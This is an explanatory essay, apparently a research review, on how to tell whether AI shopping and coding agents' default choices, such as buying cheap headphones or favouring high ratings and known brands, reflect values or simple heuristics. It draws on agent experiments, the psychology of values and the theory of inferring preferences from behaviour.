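# Telling values from heuristics in AI agents' default choices

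## What separates a value from a heuristic?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people. Many work on the web, where they shop, book flights and compare hotels. Their instructions tend to be short. A person types "buy headphones" without mentioning price, brand or sound quality, and the agent opens a shop, looks at some of the pairs on sale and buys one. This is a default choice, a choice an agent makes when its instructions don't specify a preference.

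In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked web agents to buy headphones without indicating any preference. The agents' purchases averaged about the ninth percentile of price, which the researchers read as a bias towards frugality. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) observed other agents shopping and described them as following simplistic decision rules. On the first reading, the agent has a value, a standing aim that guides its choices across situations and that it will change its methods to serve. On the second, it has a heuristic, a simple decision rule that uses a few cues (visible features such as a price, a star rating or a badge) and ignores other information.

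The distinction matters for predicting and correcting an agent's behaviour. An agent that values low cost should keep choosing cheaper options in shops and tasks where nobody has yet observed it, while a heuristic may fail as soon as the page looks different. A developer can correct a heuristic by replacing it with a better one, but a value may lead the agent to the same behaviour in another way. If that value is not the user's, the agent is spending the user's money on someone else's priorities.

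### How an agent comes to buy a cheap pair

A web agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Other software converts the web page into something the model can read, either the page's code or a screenshot, and converts the model's output into clicks, typing and scrolling. The agent reads the page, writes out some reasoning, acts, and reads the resulting page. It repeats this until it judges the task complete.

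Cherep and colleagues print the record of one such run. The agent's goal was to add "the best product" from two open tabs to the shopping cart, with no definition of "best". The agent first read the page for a Bluetooth headset that cost $38.99 and had a 70% rating from two reviews. It saved these facts and a no-returns warning to a running memory, then switched to the other tab to look at a competing product.

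Users give agents brief instructions because, as Cherep and colleagues point out, anyone who had to specify which site to use, how to filter the results and which signals to trust might as well do the shopping themselves. The agent has to fill in the rest, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues name three things it may draw on: preferences learned from its training text, preferences introduced by the reward functions of later training, and guesses about the user from earlier interactions.

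Suppose an agent told to "buy headphones" picks a $15 pair over pairs at $40 and $60. It may value low cost, or it may follow a rule such as "take the cheapest" with no further aim. It might also be relying on a user model, guessing that this user, or most users, would want to save money. Or the price may have played no part, because the agent misread a label, took the top item on a page that happened to list cheap pairs first, or would pick something else on the next run.

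A single purchase fits all of these. They come apart when something in the situation changes.

| Explanation | The price gap changes | The page changes | The user changes | The domain changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values low cost | Large savings sway it more than small ones | Same pick after a reshuffle; it looks for costs that the page hides | It leans towards saving even for a user who seems not to care | It economises on flights and hotels too, including on fees |
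| It follows "take the cheapest" | One cent counts as much as $50 | The pick depends on which price the page displays | No change, unless an instruction replaces the rule | The rule operates wherever there are prices to compare, and nowhere else |
| It guesses that the user wants to save | Large savings count for more, as they do for most shoppers | Same pick after a reshuffle, though a luxury shop may alter the guess | The pick follows the evidence about the user | The pick follows what people usually want: cheap milk, perhaps not a cheap surgeon |
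| Noise or a perception error | Little or no effect | The pick moves with position, layout or a misread label | No steady effect | No steady lean towards low cost |

The column on users is easy to misread. Agents follow instructions, so an explicit statement about the user will change almost any competent agent's choice, whatever the reason for its defaults. In tests with six models, Cherep and colleagues found that one sentence about the user's priorities, such as a tight budget, came to dominate the choice and largely suppressed the influence of other attributes. An agent could respond this way whether its default came from a value, a rule or a guess about the user. Indirect evidence is more informative. For example, a past order for studio equipment should change a guess about the user but not a "take the cheapest" rule.

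Perception and position are underrated explanations for an agent's choices. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model in the same experiments, chose whichever product it had viewed first, almost regardless of price and rating. If a page lists the bargains first, such an agent will look frugal.

The explanations can also combine. For example, a model may have learned a rule in training because the people who rated its answers liked saving money. Even a full set of such changes would rule out some explanations but leave more than one, because choices alone, without assumptions about how the chooser reasons, have been formally proven never to single out one set of values.

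### What psychologists mean by a value

According to the survey chapter *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract motivational goals that transcend situations. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually applies to a specific action, object or situation. Values also form a ranking. Most acts serve some values at the expense of others, and on Schwartz's account the trade-off among them guides the act. If an agent makes a cheap purchase and gives up nothing it cares about, the purchase is therefore weak evidence of a value.

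Schwartz also ties values to feeling, noting that people who prize independence become emotionally aroused when something threatens it. The definition used here omits feeling, so it allows an agent to have values without feeling anything. Some philosophers would add the condition that the agent must endorse the aim as its own.

Milton Rokeach, an earlier psychologist whose survey asked people to rank two sets of 18 values, counted ways of behaving as values, as well as goals. Schwartz finds no conceptual or empirical support for this. The disagreement matters in the headphones example because, on Rokeach's view, being thrifty could be a value even if it served no further goal. It would then be harder to tell from a fixed habit of buying cheap products.

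Researchers describe default choices with terms that imply more than the choices show. Conformity, one of Schwartz's ten basic values, means restraining impulses and actions that are likely to upset others or violate social expectations. An agent that clicks on the headphones with the most stars isn't restraining any impulse or action. Frugality is not one of the ten values. Gebreegziabher and colleagues take its definition from other work, as disciplined restraint in acquiring goods together with resourceful use of what one already has. An agent told to buy headphones can't decide against buying or reuse an old pair, so it can only choose a cheap one.

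A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options in a particular context. Someone can prefer the $15 pair for the gym and a $200 pair for the office without any change in what they care about. Classical economics assumed more about preferences. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes its "economic man" as having a well-organised and stable system of preferences and the skill to compute which available action ranks highest.

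Inferring values from answers about particular cases is risky even with people. Schwartz cites a widely used four-question survey that sorts respondents into materialists and post-materialists. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high, so the answers partly reflected the state of the economy. A shopping task with a discount badge on the screen is at least as specific as either survey item.

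### What a heuristic is

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, define heuristics as "efficient cognitive processes that ignore information". The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued that real decision makers lack the time, knowledge and computing power that the model of economic man assumes. Instead, they "satisfice", which means they set an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, and take the first option that meets it. An agent that stops at the first pair under $20 with four stars is satisficing. Unlike an agent that takes the cheapest pair, it may never learn whether a cheaper one was listed further down the page.

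Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, turned this idea into exact procedures. Their best-known one, take-the-best, answers questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. If the person has heard of only one of the cities, they choose that one, and if they have heard of neither, they guess. If they know both, they consider the cue they trust most, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If one city has a team and the other, as far as they know, does not, they choose the city with the team and stop. Otherwise they go on to the next cue, and they guess if the cues run out. They never add up evidence, so ten weaker cues in favour of Cologne cannot outweigh one stronger cue in favour of Hamburg. In computer simulations, this procedure matched or beat multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the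 cues together, in both speed and accuracy, so a choice made by heuristic is not necessarily a worse one.

The best headphones depend on what someone wants, whereas a city's population is a matter of fact. For choices that depend on preference, the counterpart to take-the-best is a lexicographic rule, in which a person chooses by the most important cue and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Gigerenzer and Goldstein treat the two rules as related.

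Cherep and colleagues found a pattern that looks much like such a rule, with ratings first and price second. For an agent running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, being the cheaper of two products raised the chance of selection by about 30 percentage points in ordinary pairs and by about 93 points when the ratings were equal. The stronger evidence for a rule is that once a product was clearly cheaper, further price cuts added little to its chances, which fits a rule better than an aim of spending less. The jump from 30 to 93 points is weaker evidence, because a shopper who carefully weighed both attributes would also rely more on price when the ratings tied. However, the researchers had trouble finding the full sequence of rating, then price, in the agents' written reasoning, and that reasoning may not reflect how the models decided.

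Familiar options call for a rule of their own. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, define the recognition heuristic for a choice between two objects: if a person recognises one and not the other, they infer that the recognised object scores higher on whatever is in question. How well this works depends on the recognition validity

α = R / (R + W),

where R counts the pairs in which the recognised object really does score higher and W the pairs in which it does not. Among 20 residents of Berlin, α averaged 0.95 for the sizes of Indian cities and 0.68 for the sizes of American banks.

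People often choose what they recognise even when they have information against it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 students in Chicago that German cities with a top-league football team are usually larger than those without. The students then chose between a city they recognised, which they had just learned had no team, and a city they had never heard of, which might have one. The lesson favoured the unknown city, yet in 273 of 296 such pairs, or 92%, they chose the one they recognised. Firms can exploit this habit by advertising a name instead of improving a product. The big headphone brands presumably appear far more often in a language model's training text than the small ones, so an agent that picks a famous brand may be doing something similar, without valuing popularity or conformity. However, a chooser can recognise a name without relying on it, and *The recognition heuristic*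 (Goldstein, 2023) distinguishes the recognition process from a process of evaluation.

### When a rule serves an aim

A single choice can reflect both a value and a heuristic. A person who wants to save money may buy the cheapest milk every week without thinking about it. Saving money is the value, and buying the cheapest milk is a heuristic for pursuing it with little effort. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, draws on reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, for a related distinction between the expected value of an action as a means and the intrinsic reward of an outcome. Here, buying the cheap carton has expected value as a means, and having money left over is intrinsically rewarding. An agent that had stored only the action's expected value could keep buying the same carton after doing so had stopped saving money.

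The headphones example can separate the two if we test whether the agent stops choosing the lowest listed price when doing so no longer keeps spending down. Suppose a $30 delivery charge for the $15 pair appears at checkout, while a $25 pair ships free. An agent that wants to keep spending down should switch to the $25 pair, while one that only looks for the lowest listed price will pay $45.

An agent can have the aim and still fail the test, because it may not have noticed the charge or may have run out of steps. Sticking with a rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer can even be sensible for such an agent, if checking every order isn't worth the savings. It would be strong evidence against a value if an agent read the charge, wrote down the total, had time to switch and still repeatedly bought the $15 pair.

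### Is the difference one of degree?

Some theorists doubt that a sharp line separates values from heuristics. The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how values form in the human brain. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, presents their idea that values are "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. Reward builds shards by strengthening the thoughts that led up to it. When a person sees a friend smile, for example, the brain registers a reward, and earlier thoughts, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, grow stronger and spread to similar occasions.

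If human values are made like this, being triggered by a situation cannot disqualify something from being a value. A tendency to pick the cheap pair whenever a price tag is in view would be a small, narrow shard. Frugality would be a larger shard, or a cluster of them, with more triggers and more ways of acting. Pope and Turner were writing about people, and applying their account to language models requires the further assumption that training shapes them in the same way. But the argument does not depend on all of shard theory, because Schwartz's criteria also come in degrees. A goal can hold across more or fewer situations, and it can rank higher or lower against other goals.

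Even if values and heuristics differ only in degree, the difference can be large. An agent near the heuristic end of the scale compares prices when it sees them and does nothing else that saves money. An agent near the value end also looks for the delivery charge, takes a later flight to avoid a fee, pays more for headphones that will last, and suggests repairing the old pair when it learns that only the cable has broken. Both buy the $15 pair when nothing complicates the choice, so an observer who sees only that purchase can't tell them apart. Most real agents probably fall between the two. For those agents, it makes sense to ask whether the default to the cheaper option persists across changes of price, page, user and domain, how many such changes it persists through, and whether the agent drops it when low cost is no longer a reason for the choice.

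## What do agents choose when the user states no preference?

When users state no preference, most of the agents that researchers have tested lean towards low prices, high ratings and brands they know. The finding that agents follow ratings is based on tens of thousands of choices between pairs of products, but the evidence that they hold frugality as a value comes from perhaps a dozen purchases.

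### Fourteen tasks on copied websites

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built copies of six well-known websites, including Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp and Airbnb, and filled them with listings from the originals. This kept the pages the same in every run and avoided the real sites' defences against bots. The researchers wrote 14 tasks, such as buying milk, booking a flight from Chicago to Los Angeles and picking a restaurant for dinner. Four agents attempted the tasks. In three of them, a language model (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek-V3.1) controlled a browser through the open-source library Browser-use. The fourth was Operator, OpenAI's web agent.

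In most runs, the prompt described a user called Sarah and one thing she cared about, either a broad value, such as tradition or frugality, or a narrower preference, such as vegan food or luxury. In the baseline runs, the agent received only the task. The researchers dropped the runs in which the agent never reached the final page, which left 427 records. Of these, 220 involved a value, 152 involved a preference and only 55 were baseline runs.

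Three of the tasks were purchases from the copy of Amazon. For these, the researchers calculated each baseline purchase's percentile among the available prices, where a low percentile means a cheap product.

| Item | Mean price percentile | Median price percentile | Share of purchases below the 25th percentile | Share below the 40th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 27.7 | 27.3 | – | 100% |
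| Shoes | 41.8 | 41.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Headphones | 9.4 | 9.4 | 100% | 100% |

The agents also cited price in their written reasoning, remarking that a product seemed affordable or had a discount. When a page gave no clear price cue, they often relied on ratings. One agent justified its choice by noting that the product "looks fine and has ratings". Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret the attention to price as frugality and the reliance on ratings as conformity.

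### How strong is the case for frugality?

Each row of the table probably describes about four purchases. There were 55 baseline records for 56 combinations of task and agent (14 tasks, four agents), so each agent seems to have completed each task about once. The percentiles are consistent with such small samples. For shoes and headphones, the mean equals the median to two decimal places, as it always would with two purchases or if every agent bought the same product.

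The headphone purchases are the best evidence for frugality, since all four fell in the cheapest quarter. The chance of this would have been about 0.4% (0.25⁴) if the agents had ignored price and chosen independently, but they all relied on the same ranking of search results. GPT-4o mini scored the products for each search, and the site listed them by score and reused that order for repeat searches. The scoring instructions mentioned price and value, so a cheap pair could easily have come first. The researchers also observe that the default option was usually first on the screen. Four agents that took the top result without looking at its price could have made the same purchases.

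Frugality explains the shoe purchases poorly. Half of the purchases were in the cheapest quarter, but the average was at the 42nd price percentile, so the other half must have averaged above the 58th. If each agent bought one pair, two chose cheap shoes and two chose fairly expensive ones. The shoes they bought cost $44.26 on average, only about 12% less than the $50.09 average for all the suitable pairs.

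Saving effort may explain more of these purchases than saving money. Agents took fewer steps in the baseline runs than in the others, and they tended to stop once they had found a product they could justify. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks quickly. Prices and star ratings are already on the results page, so an agent can cite them without opening any products. An agent that settles for a product it can easily justify would buy a cheap product on one page and a popular one on another.

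### Discount badges and star ratings

In six of the 14 tasks, some listings had promotional badges, such as red discount labels and gold best-seller stars. When the prompt described Sarah as frugal, agents shopping for headphones consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. In its log, one agent described a pair marked down from $107.99 to $89.99 as a good option for her. But a discount only means that a product costs less than it did before, not that it costs less than similar products.

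Choosing discounted products in a baseline run is therefore poor evidence that an agent wants to save money, since a badge can lead it away from the cheapest option. But using a crude rule doesn't prove that an agent lacks that aim. The agents in the frugality runs had it, at least in the sense that the prompt gave it to them, and they still pursued it with a crude rule.

The badges also seem to have shortened searches. In runs with a value in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 5.86 steps on tasks without badges and 2.60 on tasks with them. The average fell from 5.36 to 3.14 for DeepSeek and from 6.36 to 3.40 for Claude, while Operator's smaller drop could have been chance. The drop remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task, but part of it may come from the tasks themselves, since some had badges and others did not.

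The case for conformity has a different problem. Agents used ratings to serve several values. When Sarah valued conformity, they looked for popular, well-rated shoes. When she wanted luxury, they looked for high ratings and high prices. When she valued tradition, they talked about finding family-owned cafés but filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. Because agents used ratings under all three instructions, we can't infer a value from their use of ratings in a baseline run.

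Ratings are also evidence of quality, so an agent that wants good headphones has a reason to use ratings even if it doesn't care what other people buy. A better test of conformity would offer the agent two products, one with many buyers and mediocre ratings and the other with few buyers and excellent ratings.

### Choosing between two products

Cherep and colleagues collected far more data under tighter control. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts a web page before it reaches the agent and can change a price or add a line of text without changing the rest. As in the headset example, each agent had to choose the best product from two open tabs and add it to the cart. It received the code for the visible part of the page, without images, and could take up to ten actions.

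The main experiment used 50 pairs of products. The products in each pair came from the same category, their ratings were at most 10 percentage points apart, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more than the other. The researchers left out multipacks and products with suggestive titles, such as "top-rated". They combined each pair with each of ten sales messages, placing the message on the first product, the second or neither, which made 1,500 set-ups. They tested 17 models on these set-ups, and follow-up experiments brought the total to more than 80,000 trials. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each.

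The table below gives the results for some of the models. Each figure is how many percentage points a feature added to a product's chance of selection. For the last column, the software overwrote the prices so that both products cost the same, and the figure is the remaining lean towards the originally cheaper one.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price, ordinary pairs | Lower price, equal ratings | Formerly lower price, equal ratings and prices |
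|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81 | 12 | 56 | −15 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | −12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | −5 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | −10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 21 | 34 | 52 | −3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 9 | – | – |

In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by 34 to 81 points. For people, the increase was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is imperfect because the 30 people presumably had different tastes, and in their average, those who look for bargains partly cancel out those who distrust cheap products. A model's 1,500 choices are more like repeated answers from a single shopper, so they could follow a steadier pattern even if the model used the same cues as people do.

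To see what agents do when ratings can't guide them, the researchers selected new pairs of products with identical ratings. Most models then relied much more on price, but the effect of price on Claude Sonnet 4 shrank and became indistinguishable from chance. When the software also made the prices equal, no model clearly favored the product that had been cheaper. The agents had therefore been responding to the printed price, not to something else about the cheaper products, such as a better description.

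A smaller experiment with six models and 20 sets of three products gave similar results. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 74 to 98 percentage points, and having the lowest price raised it by 42 to 57.

The sales messages mattered most when ratings and prices were equal, shifting choices by roughly 10 to 60 points in 14 of the 17 models. The most effective message called the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, and the second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". A free second item is more useful for cheese than for digital cameras, yet the estimated effect of that offer in the ordinary pairs was 42% for consumables and 37% for durable goods. The similar figures suggest that many agents responded more to the words of the offer than to the value of a second item. However, a free second camera does no harm, so a careful shopper might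 also use the offer to choose between two similar products.

Overall, these agents do not look frugal. We estimate that o3 would pay more for a better rating about 81% of the time. We get this figure by starting from an even chance of 50%, adding half of o3's rating effect and subtracting half of its price effect. But the instruction was to choose the "best" product, which could lead an agent to put quality first, whereas Gebreegziabher and colleagues told their agents only to buy headphones. That difference in wording alone might explain why their agents appear to save money and these appear to spend it.

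### One pair of headphones, two rules

The results are also relevant to how agents combine price and rating. Suppose headphones A cost $45 and have a rating of 80%, while headphones B cost $36 and have a rating of 74%. This pair would have been within the limits of the main experiment.

A lexicographic rule that puts ratings first picks A, because A is rated 80% and B 74%. Cutting B's price to $30 doesn't change the choice, because the rule compares prices only when ratings tie. If B's rating rose to 80%, the rule would pick B for being cheaper, even if the difference were only one cent.

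A weighted trade-off combines both attributes into a single score. If the chooser considers each rating point worth $2, the score is

score = 2 × rating − price.

A then scores 160 − 45 = 115 and B scores 148 − 36 = 112, so A wins by 3. If B's price drops to $30, B scores 118 and wins by 3. Choosers are rarely consistent when two scores are close, and a common way to model this is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/5)),

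where P(B) is the chance of choosing B, d is B's lead in score, and the 5 sets how inconsistent the chooser is. In the table, A always costs $45 and has a rating of 80%.

| Headphones B | Ratings-first rule picks | B's lead under the trade-off | Chance of choosing B under the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36, 74% | A | −3 | 35% |
| $30, 74% | A | 3 | 65% |
| $44, 80% | B | 1 | 55% |
| $36, 80% | B | 9 | 86% |
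| $30, 80% | B | 15 | 95% |

The size of the saving matters only under the trade-off, so the weak effect of further price cuts seems to favour the rule. In the pairs Cherep and colleagues chose to test this, even a price difference of 100% only modestly increased the cheaper product's chances of being chosen. A rating advantage of one point rarely had a clear effect either, except on Claude Sonnet 4.

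But the response to large savings can also be flat because the agent already picks the cheaper product almost every time. By the same kind of estimate as for o3, Llama 4 Maverick picked the cheaper product in about 97% of pairs with equal ratings. A chooser who cared a great deal about price would reach that level with a small saving and then appear indifferent to larger ones. Tiny savings, as in the row where B costs $44, would be more informative because the rule predicts B almost every time, while the trade-off predicts a close to even choice.

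The results from the ordinary pairs are evidence against the strict rule. If ratings always came first, price could matter only when the ratings tied, yet being cheaper clearly raised a product's chances in 13 of the 17 models. Some of the 50 pairs may have had tied ratings, since the researchers set only a maximum gap. But for the strict rule to explain Llama 4 Maverick's price effects in both kinds of pairs, about a third of the ordinary pairs would have to be ties (30/93). The same calculation gives 18% for o3 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although every model saw the same pairs. These figures are rough, partly because the pairs with equal ratings were different products, but they differ so much that it's unlikely all three models followed the strict rule.

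A looser rule fits better. An agent might treat ratings within a few points of each other as equal and then compare prices. With a tolerance of seven points, it would choose B at $36 despite the lower rating, and differences in tolerance could explain why some models responded to price more than others. An agent that traded off price against rating, but considered only which product was cheaper and which was rated higher, not by how much, would look very similar. Either rule would differ from aiming to spend less, because the size of the saving would not matter.

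### Do agents prefer brands they know?

Chu and Hou (2026) tested the effect of brand names in *Incumbent Advantage* by giving GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A model that ignored brands would recommend the real one about 10% of the time. The models recommended it in all 670 valid trials.

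This perfect score shows that the lean towards known names is consistent, but not that it is strong, because even a slight lean can settle every trial when products differ only in name. To measure its strength, Chu and Hou paired a real brand with an invented one and improved the invented brand's offer step by step. They estimate that, on average across the three models, the invented brand would win half the time with a price 7.3% lower or a rating 0.075 stars higher. In a separate test, the models chose a real brand with clearly worse specifications in only about 3% of trials. Chu and Hou conclude that a familiar brand works as a tiebreaker.

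That description fits Claude less well than the other two models. As the invented brand's rating advantage grew, Claude's rate of choosing it levelled off at about 42%. Because the rate still had plenty of room to rise, the plateau is consistent with a rule that considers only which rating is higher, rather than a trade-off that weighs the size of the gap. However, 42% is an average, and Claude may have switched readily for some products and hardly ever for others.

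A buyer can also infer something about quality from a known name. Chu and Hou point out that their brand effect includes everything a model has learned about a brand, from its product range to what customers think of it. A buyer who cared only about quality could sensibly use that knowledge to choose between otherwise identical listings.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, came closer to separating recognition from popularity by changing only the names on real product pages. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked each altered page against four unaltered ones for 24 shopping questions from the Italian market. The altered page's average rank, from 1 (top) to 5 (bottom), was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one.

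The researchers also put the names of other real brands and an invented product name on the page. A lesser-known brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one. Any difference in rank between the lesser-known brand and one with at least four times as many Google searches was small enough to be chance. So among recognised brands, popularity seemed to add little. This resembles the recognition heuristic, and it is some evidence against the idea that models favour familiar brands out of conformity, since conformity should favour the more popular brand.

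The effect is much weaker than in the lists of identical skincare products, presumably because the five pages differed in content, so the models had other things to compare.

Popularity matters when a model has to come up with the options itself. Monaco and colleagues asked three AI search systems open questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared in the answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Some of this skew arose before the systems had read anything. Among the travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first search query, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. A web agent could therefore favour popular brands because of what it searches for, even if it fairly compares the pages it finds.

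Neither of these studies had agents browse a shop and buy something, so the evidence that shopping agents default to familiar brands is weaker than the evidence about price and ratings.

### Familiar languages and tools in programming

People often ask for software without naming a language or a library (a package of ready-made code), so programming is another place to look for familiar defaults. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which must have encouraged this, although the researchers found similar preferences with other prompts.

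Twist and colleagues also asked models for initial code for five projects where speed matters and Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a faster language. Twist and colleagues conclude that models put familiarity and popularity ahead of suitability. The choice could also reflect a guess about the user, since someone who doesn't name a language may well be a beginner, and Python is easier to read than Rust.

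A simple preference for the familiar is a less plausible explanation for the choices of newer models. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a report from Amplifying, a firm that sells such tests to software vendors, examines the choices of Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The prompts were requests such as "add caching" (storing copies of frequently used data), and none named a tool. In some categories the agent always chose an established product. For example, it chose the payment service Stripe in all 21 payment picks. Yet its most common choice overall, at 21% of 761 picks, was to write the feature itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11% of its picks.

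The caching requests show that a model can know a tool well and still not choose it. Fable 5 mentioned Redis, a long-established caching program, as an alternative or in passing in 75% of its caching answers, but chose it in only 21%. It wrote its own cache in 57%. In one project, it explained that a simple cache suited a single-process program and that Redis could replace it later. This seems like a judgement about the project, although the explanation may not reflect how the model decided.

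Such defaults also change from one model version to the next. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for further experiments, reviews two earlier studies and suggests that library preferences come from the underlying model, not from a particular tool or prompt.

On small matters of coding style, agents can share the same defaults but readily drop them to match existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, six choices between two options that work equally well, such as sending an ID as a number or as text. When the project had no relevant examples, all four agents favoured the same option in each choice. When all the existing examples used the opposite option, the agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 trials.

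The instructions in those trials asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so we can't treat the switch as spontaneous. But the agents mainly followed the files closest to the task. They adopted the opposite option in 96% of trials when the three most closely related files used it, but in only 4% when three similar files for another part of the same program used it instead. An agent trying to keep the whole program consistent would have had to weigh both sets of files, whereas a rule of copying the nearest example explains most of the difference.

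## Can choices alone tell a value from a heuristic?

An agent that keeps buying cheap headphones may value low cost or may be following a rule, and even a complete record of its behaviour would not be enough by itself to tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about people, whose preferences AI researchers hope to infer from their behaviour, but the proof applies equally to AI agents.

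### One equation with two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a chooser as having two parts. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the chooser wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes the chooser's skills, biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is the policy, π, a full list of what the chooser does in every situation:

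p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the agent's policy π, which depends on both its reward function R and the planner that turns R into behaviour. Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because for any R, some planner produces π from it. One such planner ignores R and always produces π.

Suppose an agent always buys the item with the lowest listed price, and a shop sells headphones at $15, $40 and $60. Each of these three pairs of planner and reward fits the agent's record perfectly.

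| Explanation | Planner | Reward for buying the $15 pair | Reward for $40 | Reward for $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser of "doing exactly this" | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule-follower with no reward | Takes the lowest listed price, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect minimiser of the opposite reward | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 |

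The minimiser dislikes buying the cheapest pair and always does what it dislikes most. Armstrong and Mindermann call such combinations of preference and decision rule degenerate, and nobody would seriously propose one to explain a person's choices.

But sensible explanations can conflict just as sharply. In their poker example, Alice has a full house and calls instead of folding against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but calling is a reasonable way to pursue either.

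### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can be used to generate π, so its shortest program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs come close to that minimum. For example, the program for the rule-follower is just the program for π plus an instruction to ignore rewards.

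A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account would have to include the size of that effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture.

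Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely changes the length of the program. For example, the explanation that someone wants to save money and succeeds is about as simple as the explanation that they want to waste money and always fail.

Under the theorem, tests can still distinguish agents with different policies. In the earlier example of the $30 delivery charge, a test can distinguish an agent that switches to the pair with free shipping from one that doesn't. But without further assumptions, no test can show whether the agent that switched wants to save money or follows a longer rule, "take the lowest total".

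If we knew the agent's whole policy, our predictions would be the same under either description. In practice, we see only a small part of the policy, and the descriptions lead us to different guesses about the rest. For example, an agent that wants to save money might suggest repairing an old pair, while a rule about totals applies only to things for sale.

### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observers can't get these assumptions from behaviour, but people rely on them whenever they judge what someone else wants.

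Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer reward functions from behaviour, usually assume that an agent picks better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out an agent that perfectly minimises its reward, but not one that perfectly maximises a reward for doing exactly what it did, because that agent never makes a mistake. An observer can exclude the second agent by requiring that rewards depend on outcomes, such as having money left over, and not on following a rule. This requirement fits the definition of a value as a standing aim.

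A wrong assumption about the planner can lead to a wrong conclusion about the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month in advance, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that they enjoy writing late into the night, when they actually misjudged how long the paper would take. Wrong assumptions about the planner are common, since *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the field's standard models of behaviour as misspecified in most applications.

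Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, using simulated choosers with known biases. They assumed that a chooser plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that it is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what it wants in some of the tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network representing it introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

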